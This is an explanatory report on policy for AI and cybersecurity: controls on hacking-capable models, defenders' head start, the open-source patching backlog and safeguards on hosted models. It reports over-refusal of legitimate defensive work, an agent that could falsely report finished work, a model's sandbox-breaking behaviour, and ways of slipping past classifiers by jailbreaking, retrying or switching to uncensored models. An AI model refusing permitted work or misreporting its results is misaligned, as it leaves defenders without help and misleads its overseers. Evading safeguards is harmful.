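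Commercial controls are unlikely to stop a determined state from building its own agents. Dubber and Lazar argue that states will want them as leverage, to threaten a rival's electricity or water supply, and as a deterrent, set to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the state's leadership or cut it off from the internet. Automatic retaliation may appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar want states to keep such agents away from rogue actors, but they also recommend manual backups for critical infrastructure and research on disabling runaway agents. Keeping state agents away from criminals will be difficult because some state hackers moonlight for criminal gangs.

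Whether a control can bind anyone also depends on who supplies the capability. Lohn describes three situations:

- **A few organisations hold the capability and control access.** The models may be too expensive for others to train and run, or may depend on a secret algorithm or a new chip. General AI could also spread widely while governments keep a lead in hacking because they alone hold classified data and tools.
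- **A few organisations supply the capability but have limited control over its use.** They may have too many customers and requests to check, and rejected customers may turn to a provider with looser rules.
- **The capability is widely available.** Competitors can reproduce it cheaply, or a developer has released it, and nobody can reliably see who uses it.

All three situations can exist at once for different levels of ability. In December 2026, anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 at some multi-step intrusions, but only closed models had solved Zero Energy. A control on hosted models can therefore withhold only the abilities that open-weight models still lack, and those abilities change every few months. Lohn adds that attackers do not always need the best model. A cheaper model is enough for a simple task, and a faster model can beat a more capable one when speed matters.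 Since most attacks use known flaws, even a perfect control on the strongest models would leave much ordinary cybercrime unaffected.

### The case against restriction

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the broadest case against control. Saxe argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. Attackers have open-weight models that are only a few months behind closed ones, and Saxe thinks they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse. Restricting closed models would therefore mostly limit defenders.

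Defenders outnumber attackers, and Lohn explains how this helps them. When one organisation discovers a new attack technique, security products can quickly warn thousands of others. Defenders' numbers also create a large market for new defences. But outnumbering attackers helps less when a hospital or small utility cannot install those defences. AI may also increase the number of attackers.

Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored models is doubtful. The GTG-1002 group ran its campaign through Claude Code, and the records Talos collected came from attackers using hosted tools. Attackers who avoided these tools would not have left such records on their machines, so the Talos research does not show how common avoidance is. The incident database does not show this either, because it names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases. Talos did see one attacker abandon a model that refused a request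 and finish the job with an uncensored one, as Saxe would expect.

Whether restricting models mostly constrains defenders therefore depends on the task. For routine intrusions, attackers have good substitutes for the restricted models, so Saxe is probably right. For difficult exploits, the July 2026 test of Kimi K3 suggests that the substitutes were much worse. Restricting the best models could still slow attackers in developing those exploits while that gap lasts.

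Saxe also argued in July that attackers had used AI for years without causing a crisis. The NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September weakens this argument, although those attacks exploited old vulnerabilities. Saxe's recommendations do not depend on the argument, and they include some controls. Saxe wants developers to make strong closed models widely available but to monitor them, detect abuse and respond quickly. Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, mainly to avoid dependence on Chinese ones.

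Matthew Ferren, who previously worked on military cyber strategy at the US Department of Defense, shares Saxe's preference for wide access but supports more restrictions on China. Ferren wrote *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, shortly after the US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In it, Ferren argues that as many defenders as possible should have these capabilities, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". Ferren estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind and wants the United States to spend that time patching, with public money where companies will not pay. Ferren would also limit China's access to advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

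Ferren compares making agents widely available with open-source software and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Both expose weaknesses but make systems safer overall. The comparison is imperfect because bug bounty reports go to someone who can fix the flaw, while an attacker who finds a flaw with an agent tells nobody. Wide access reduces harm only if defenders find and fix flaws faster than the additional attackers exploit them.

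### Using the time to adapt

AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed a middle course in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes between controlling the best models of the day and controlling a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so governments can focus on a few very large projects. But the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once someone has reached it. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, so a permanent ban would have to cover more people and smaller computers over time.

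Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that real nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

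Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into widely used security products, and plan how to recover from major attacks. Toner thinks the buffer could be lengthened by limited, targeted delay, such as the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private, and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a related case for adaptation a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They expected limits on the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grew, and noted that such limits also block beneficial uses.

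Toner admits that adaptation might fail. The buffer could be too short, or infrastructure operators could find it too hard to change their practices. A new technique might also make public models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Toner and IAPS both reject permanent denial and accept a temporary delay, so their positions are closer than the title of Toner's essay suggests. Saxe disagrees with them that a temporary delay is worth the harm to defenders.

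### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

If AI helps defenders more than attackers, restricting it does harm. Lohn collected nine existing arguments that cyberspace favours defence and nine that it favours offence, then considered how AI might change each. Defenders design their own networks, can observe what happens on them, and can disconnect anything too risky. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need only one success. Lohn found no single answer for the whole field about which side AI favours.

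Expert-level AI could help a small company set up its network as securely as a large one. Defenders can also run large models on their own machines, while an intruder must either use a small model inside the network or send data out and risk discovery. Defenders lose this advantage when an attacker searches public source code on a private computer. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes, because an unreliable attacking agent wastes an attempt, while an unreliable defensive agent could cause the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, such as by wrongly shutting down a hospital's systems.

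*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says AI has traditionally helped defenders by automating their work and responding to attacks in real time. It warns that newer models could favour attackers, partly because the best ones are expensive to run. A defender has to check every system it owns, while an attacker can spend the same money on the most promising target.

The balance may also change as both sides use more AI. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that additional investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders fix a share s of the flaws they find before anyone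 exploits them. The average number of flaws that attackers can use is then:

usable flaws = N × p × (1 − s × p)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find in time | Usable flaws if they fix half in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better AI on both sides helps attackers at first and then helps defenders, who eventually find and fix nearly every flaw. The turning point comes when p, the chance that each side finds a given flaw, reaches 1/(2s), where s is the share of their findings that defenders fix in time. If defenders fix half or fewer in time, p never passes that point, and better AI on both sides keeps giving attackers more flaws to use. This calculation is crude. In practice, both sides may use similar AI models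 and find the same flaws, which would help defenders who patch quickly.

The same release can therefore make a browser with automatic updates safer and a hospital with old equipment less safe. Delaying the release could help the hospital most, but only if someone uses the time to help it patch faster or to isolate the equipment it cannot patch.

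## How much is a head start worth to defenders?

Delaying attackers helps only to the extent that defenders use the time to repair their software. In spring 2026 the White House based its response to Mythos Preview on this idea. According to Ferren's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, American companies and agencies were to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries acquired similar tools.

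The head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it. Some estimates are longer than AISI's four to seven months or the three to eight months that Ferren cites. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most assessments expect China to have the capability in slightly less than a year, if it does not have it already. It is harder to establish how much defenders can repair in that time, and the public data are discouraging.

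### A simple model

Suppose that defenders know about a fixed set of flaws when the head start begins, and that each month they fix the same fraction of the flaws still open. If the average flaw takes T months to fix and attackers arrive after L months, the share still open when they arrive is:

share still open = exp(−L/T)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The values below are purely illustrative.

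| Head start (L) | Average repair time (T) | Share still open |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 14% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 61% |
| 9 months | 12 months | 47% |
| 9 months | 18 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 8 months | 47% |

A six-month head start is worth a lot to defenders who repair a flaw in three months on average, but much less to those who take a year. If repair takes a year on average, a control that extends the head start from six months to nine reduces the open share from 61 to 47 percent. But if the same control also keeps good tools away from defenders and lengthens their average repair time from 12 months to 18, the open share is 61 percent, the same as without the control.

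The result depends only on the ratio of L to T, so a control helps only if it lengthens the head start by a larger proportion than it lengthens repair. If it extends the head start by half but slows repair by a fifth, the open share still falls from 61 to 54 percent. Governments can also get the same benefit without delaying anyone. Cutting the average repair time from 12 months to 8 lowers the open share as much as extending the head start from 6 months to 9.

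The model leaves out several things, and most of them make a head start look more valuable than it is:

- **New flaws.** Programmers keep making mistakes. If r new flaws appear each month, the number open eventually settles at r × T, however long the head start was. Ten new flaws a month with a repair time of 12 months leave about 120 open at any moment, while a repair time of 3 months leaves 30. A head start is a one-off gain, but faster repair keeps helping.
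- **Devices that never get updates.** If a fifth of the affected machines never receive a patch, the best result in the table worsens from 14 to 31 percent, and no head start can bring it below 20.
- **Patches that reveal flaws.** The formula treats a flaw as gone once someone fixes it, but attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit during what Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the "patch gap", the time before users install it. A burst of patches can therefore temporarily make slow installers less safe.
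- **Attackers with their own methods.** A state agency that found a flaw by hand years ago does not need to wait for an agent. For that attacker, L is zero.

The formula also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, although attackers exploit very few of them.

### What Project Glasswing's partners found

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 initial partners whose software many other organisations depend on. Anthropic reported that by late May 2026, about a month after the launch, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's delivery infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

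*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. Organisations had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total high or critical. The figures are based on a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiplier may be too high, since partners with many findings had more reason to answer.

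These totals count flaws found, and Anthropic did not publish a matching total for flaws fixed. But a few partners reported faster patching. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies control their own code and pay people to repair it, so their results are probably close to the best case for patching.

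Outsiders cannot check most of this. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without announcing which findings came from the project, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's open-source work. Security technologist Bruce Schneier was harsher about the May results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details.

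Anthropic has since partly addressed this complaint with a public ledger containing a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that it matches the earlier entry. But the ledger covers only open-source software, so readers still have to trust Anthropic and its partners about the 129,000 flaws.

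### The open-source backlog

Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects by May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, recorded the progress at that point, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

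| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. The share of machines that are safe is therefore lower, by an amount that can't be calculated from these figures.

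The dashboard showed 421 patches around the start of September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so maintainers released roughly 100 patches a month both before and after that date. This steady rate does not fit the exponential formula, in which a larger backlog produces more repairs each month. Maintainers seem instead to have a fixed amount of labour, however many flaws Anthropic finds. If so, better flaw-finding alone leaves a larger share of known flaws unpatched.

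The figures also give a rough minimum for the average repair time. If all 629 patches fixed flaws from among the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, then 61 percent of those flaws were still open more than five months later. Under the formula, that implies an average repair time of about 11 months or more. The true time could be shorter if many of the May reports were duplicates, which Anthropic later removed from its totals, or if maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it.

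In May, Anthropic gave a much shorter repair time, an average of two weeks for a high or critical flaw. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported. An average over finished repairs leaves out the flaws that are still open, so two weeks probably describes the ones that maintainers fixed first. If every flaw had taken two weeks to fix, almost none would have been open by November.

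In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw is published, some patches had not been counted, and the people who repair open-source software were overloaded. By November, the first explanation no longer applied to the flaws reported in May.

The security company VulnCheck judges the same data more harshly. It counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". Cornelißen traces the difference between 217 and 629 to how fixes are counted. The ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers later released a fix, even if they never replied to the report.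 Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post. Even by the higher count, seven of every eight reported flaws have no patch.

VulnCheck also argues that other people discover the same flaws while findings wait in Anthropic's queue. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, found that maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic told them. If other researchers can find a flaw while its report waits, attackers probably can too. VulnCheck also points to duplicates in the ledger, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, but these are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as findings that match another of Anthropic's own, so they mostly show that its models reported the same flaw several times.

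Much of the waiting happens before a maintainer hears anything. Six outside security firms check findings for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966, or about 17 percent. They judged 6,009 to be real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check.

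In the spring, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a later series, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This spares its maintainers the work of private coordination, but attackers can read the reports too. That risk is acceptable if the flaws stay minor, but it is greater if agents can combine several into a serious attack, as Mythos Preview did for some of its early users.

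### Black October

The backlog at Anthropic is part of a much larger rise in reported vulnerabilities. Disclosures from all sources doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to an article on the news site The Record about a Google study (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By 9 November, organisations had published more than 93,000 official vulnerability records that year, of which VulnCheck attributed only 442 to Anthropic.

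In late October, commentators began to call the month "Black October", but they used the name for different things. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, ties it to a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, including one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) applies it to a wave of reported cyber incidents. The difference matters because disclosing a flaw is often a success for defenders, while an incident usually is not.

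Kedrosky (2026), in *The Hackening Has Begun*, calculated on 24 October that 5.2 percent of all critical vulnerabilities ever reported had become public that month, and estimated that roughly half of those ever found date from 2026. If both figures are right, the average month of 2026 contributed about 5 percent, and October was on course for nearly 7. October was therefore worse than average in an already extraordinary year, and much of the resulting work had been building up since spring.

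Attackers exploited more flaws as disclosures rose. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Its researchers attributed the increase to fast exploitation of selected high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. One of its analysts told The Record that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches and software versions than to search for unknown flaws. If so, publishing patches faster without installing them faster gives attackers more flaws to find this way and exploit.

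Still, 141 is well under 1 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those months. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that have been exploited. The Hacker News infers that many flaws found by AI are of little use to attackers. Anthropic and the maintainers may instead have fixed the useful ones in time, and the count is consistent with both explanations. Either way, defenders who fix the few flaws attackers would use early may be much safer than the average repair time suggests.

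Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the surge also strained the people who respond to break-ins, and says this "seems like the system working", because more people and money were going into repairs. But the strain could equally mean that the system is close to its limit, and many organisations rely on the same small security team to investigate incidents and install patches.

Lambert's essay also raises the possibility that the head start mattered less than its supporters thought. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level without visible disaster. After Black October, Lambert largely kept this view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult transition. However, defenders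 had been patching with Mythos Preview and similar models for months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, so the head start may partly explain why no visible disaster followed.

### What speeds repair

Repair time matters as much as the length of the head start, so the most useful measures reduce the workload of the people doing the repairs. Open-source maintainers have to work out which reports are real, write and test a fix, and get users to install it.

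**Triage** means checking reports and deciding which to handle first. A good report includes a demonstration that lets the maintainer reproduce the problem. Cornelißen's own small project, KIberschutz, double-checks every finding and prepares such evidence before it contacts anyone. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the flaws. The sample is small, and Cornelißen has an interest in the result, but the contrast with 12 percent suggests that careful reports save maintainers time. However, careful checking limits how many reports a team can send.

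Maintainers also need reliable severity ratings so they can postpone minor flaws. Garrity compared ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. At those rates, a maintainer who receives ten reports will find about nine marked urgent and still have to read them all to identify the five or so that are actually urgent.

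In October, Anthropic tried to shorten the queue by making outside review optional. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a scanner that sends results to projects immediately. It argues that models have become much more reliable. On one academic test, the share of flaws that language models found rose from under 20 percent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. VulnCheck objects that the scanner shifts the checking to maintainers. Projects must sign up, however, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for those already able to keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service may therefore help well-staffed projects while overloaded ones keep waiting.

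**Automated patching** would reduce the work of writing fixes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. On average, they took about 45 minutes to submit a patch. The organisers judged patches largely by automatic tests, whereas in a real project a maintainer usually has to read and accept each one.

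Newer products keep that human step. With Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a company scans its own code, and the model writes a patch for each confirmed flaw. A programmer reviews each patch and decides whether to use it. In the first three weeks after the product's public test release in May 2026, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with it. Open-source maintainers took more than five months to patch 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic says most of the difference arose because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordination between strangers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much time the automatic patches saved.

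CSIS finds that AI speeds up some types of repair, but that the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled settings. It also cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10 percent of cases. If one automatic patch in ten created a new flaw and human patches created none, automatic repair would have to be about 11 percent faster to achieve the same net reduction in flaws. A tool that works in minutes can easily do that, provided someone catches the rare patch that makes things much worse, so human review will probably remain the slowest step for important software.

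**Funding** can buy some of that review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a newer fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude. Credits are most useful for checking reports and drafting patches. They do not pay volunteers to review those patches, and the data suggest that volunteers' time is what is short. Ferren doubts that AI companies will keep paying, because those that want to go public may find it hard to convince investors that large gifts are justified. Ferren therefore calls for public money. CSIS similarly wants Congress to fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, with a federal clearinghouse to set priorities.

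Under **coordinated disclosure**, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers first and publishes the details later, which gives the maintainers time to work in private. By convention, the finder publishes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to install it. A deadline pushes slow companies to act, but it can also expose users whose software has no patch yet.

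Under a new policy, Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will reduce this to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The case for shorter deadlines gets stronger as attackers gain agents that can find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But overloaded volunteers could not meet these deadlines. With an average repair time of 11 months, the formula leaves 76 percent of flaws open after 90 days and 91 percent after 30. Large companies with paid security teams can repair flaws much faster, so a single deadline would hurt volunteer projects most.

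Getting users to install patches needs different measures. In May, Anthropic advised software makers to make updates easier and to remind users still running vulnerable versions to install them. It advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. It also recommended precautions that work even when a patch is late, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed records of network activity.

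## Can safeguards stop attackers and still let defenders work?

Defenders who want to repair software faster need models to do dual-use tasks. A company that hosts a powerful model must decide which requests for these tasks to allow, usually without knowing who sent them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), restrictions meant to prevent harm have made legitimate work harder.

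### The layers on a hosted model

Providers combine several safeguards because each one makes mistakes. The first is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of these refusals without the other safeguards. Testers gave the model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 acceptable ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, ten times each. The model refused 90.3 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4 percent of the acceptable ones. Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking, refused only 83.6 percent of the malicious requests but helped with 99.7 percent of the acceptable ones.

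Since almost one malicious request in ten got past the training, a very capable model needs another check. Anthropic and OpenAI both add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. In Fable 5.1, a simple detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that appears related to hacking. A separate language model then checks only the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. This avoids running a second language model on every request.

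When Fable's classifiers block a request, most interfaces send it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, and Anthropic warns that it may block the request too. This fallback makes a wrongful block less harmful, because the user usually loses only the difference in capability between the two models. It also limits what an attacker gains. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that the company considers Fable 5.1 no more useful for such tasks than Opus 4.8.

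Providers also review conversations afterwards and can suspend accounts that look dangerous. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude helps sort this traffic. After each answer, an automatic instruction prompts the model to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most urgent ones. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they do not count attacks that both missed.

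When a provider reviews flagged requests after the model has answered, a mistaken flag takes some of a reviewer's time but does not interrupt the customer's work. The provider can therefore flag requests on weaker evidence than it would need to block them immediately. Suspending the account prevents further misuse through it, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already provided.

### Fable 5's safety margin

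Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 only to selected defenders. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards were all that separated a public product from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. In July, Anthropic published the rules behind Fable 5's classifiers, which sort security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
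|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
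| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow it; most blocks are errors |

Dual-use requests are ambiguous because a classifier usually has no information about who sent them or with whose permission. Its developer therefore has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more attacks that look almost innocent. It also makes jailbreaks less useful, because many of them get a request only slightly past the classifier, and with a wide margin those requests are usually still harmless.

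At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure is of little use to defenders because it also includes blocks on biology, chemistry and distillation attempts, and most sessions don't involve any of these subjects. Suppose 4 percent of sessions triggered a block, all of them among the 8 percent that touched on a sensitive subject. The classifiers would then have interrupted half of the sensitive sessions.

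Anthropic's definition of a false positive also excludes some blocks on legitimate work. The company counts only blocks on uses that the classifier is not meant to stop. When Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester whose client has given permission, the block is not counted because the classifier is working as intended. Anthropic could therefore reduce its count of false positives to zero and still keep the model from many defenders.

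Changing the rules can help these defenders more than improving the classifier. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule favours defenders without checking anyone's identity, but it does not work for open-source software, whose code attackers can read too. It also stops a hospital from searching for flaws in compiled software it has bought.

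### Why rare attackers cause many wrongful blocks

Even an accurate classifier can block far more defenders than attackers, because attackers send so few of the requests. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest:

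malicious requests blocked = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

legitimate requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

Only about 2 percent of the blocked requests are malicious. The provider can improve this ratio by making the classifier more accurate or by moving known defenders to a tier with fewer restrictions:

| Situation | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests that get through |
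|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 990 | 49,950 | 10 |
| The classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent instead of 5 | 990 | 9,990 | 10 |
| Vetting moves 80 percent of legitimate requests to another tier, and no attacker follows | 990 | 9,990 | 10 |
| The same, but 10 percent of malicious requests follow | 891 | 9,990 | 109 |

Successful vetting prevents as many wrongful blocks as a classifier that makes one-fifth as many mistakes. But if the less restricted tier has no classifier and a tenth of the malicious requests reach it, about eleven times as many malicious requests get through in total, as the last row shows. Providers can limit this by keeping some checks on vetted users, but that brings back some of the wrongful blocks. Anthropic tells approved security professionals that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work.

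Small error rates also add up when an agent makes many requests. If each request independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent that made 50 requests would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one interruption. In practice the errors are not independent, because they depend on the kind of work, so a malware analyst sees blocks constantly while a web designer may never see one.

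A classifier needs account-level review behind it because attackers can keep trying. Someone who tries a hundred times is much more likely to get past a filter that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests than someone who tries once. A provider that notices dozens of blocked requests from one account can close it before an attempt succeeds.

### What defenders ran into

During the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests that the students sent to AI models, all of them for legitimate defensive work. The models refused 12.2 percent overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

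| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening, which means removing weaknesses from a computer's setup | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The wording of a request also affected refusals. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the others. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission or were on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of requests without such statements. When the researchers removed the statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent, so most of the difference came from the statements rather than the tasks.

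The overall refusal rates are weak evidence about current models, because the three that Campbell and colleagues studied date from 2024. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals, which raised the rates. Every request was legitimate, so the study cannot show how many attacks the same refusals would have stopped. The differences between tasks are more informative. The models were least helpful with work that requires defenders to discuss attacks in detail, and a team under attack has little time to rephrase its questions. An automated defensive agent may not rephrase them at all, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished.

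Similar complaints followed the release of Fable 5. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the safeguards had sent routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks to the weaker model. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that other professionals also complained about blocks on ordinary defensive work. Anthropic classifies incident response as benign, so at least some of these blocks were errors even by the company's narrow definition.

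Malware analysis is a less clear case. In July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart to see how it works among the benign uses its classifiers should allow. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for special access. Either the classifiers still could not distinguish studying malware from writing it, or Anthropic had become more cautious.

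*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, put 120 ordinary academic questions to the model. The safeguards wrongly blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 15 on computer security. Fifteen questions are too few to rule out that the safeguards wrongly block nearly 20 percent of security questions. They were also multiple-choice questions about concepts, whereas the professionals were asking the model to do actual work. The test also found that, in the version of Claude Code it used, a block produced an error message instead of an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Such an error can stop a whole team of agents.

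In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. The article also reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect about 60 percent fewer security-related interventions per session. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

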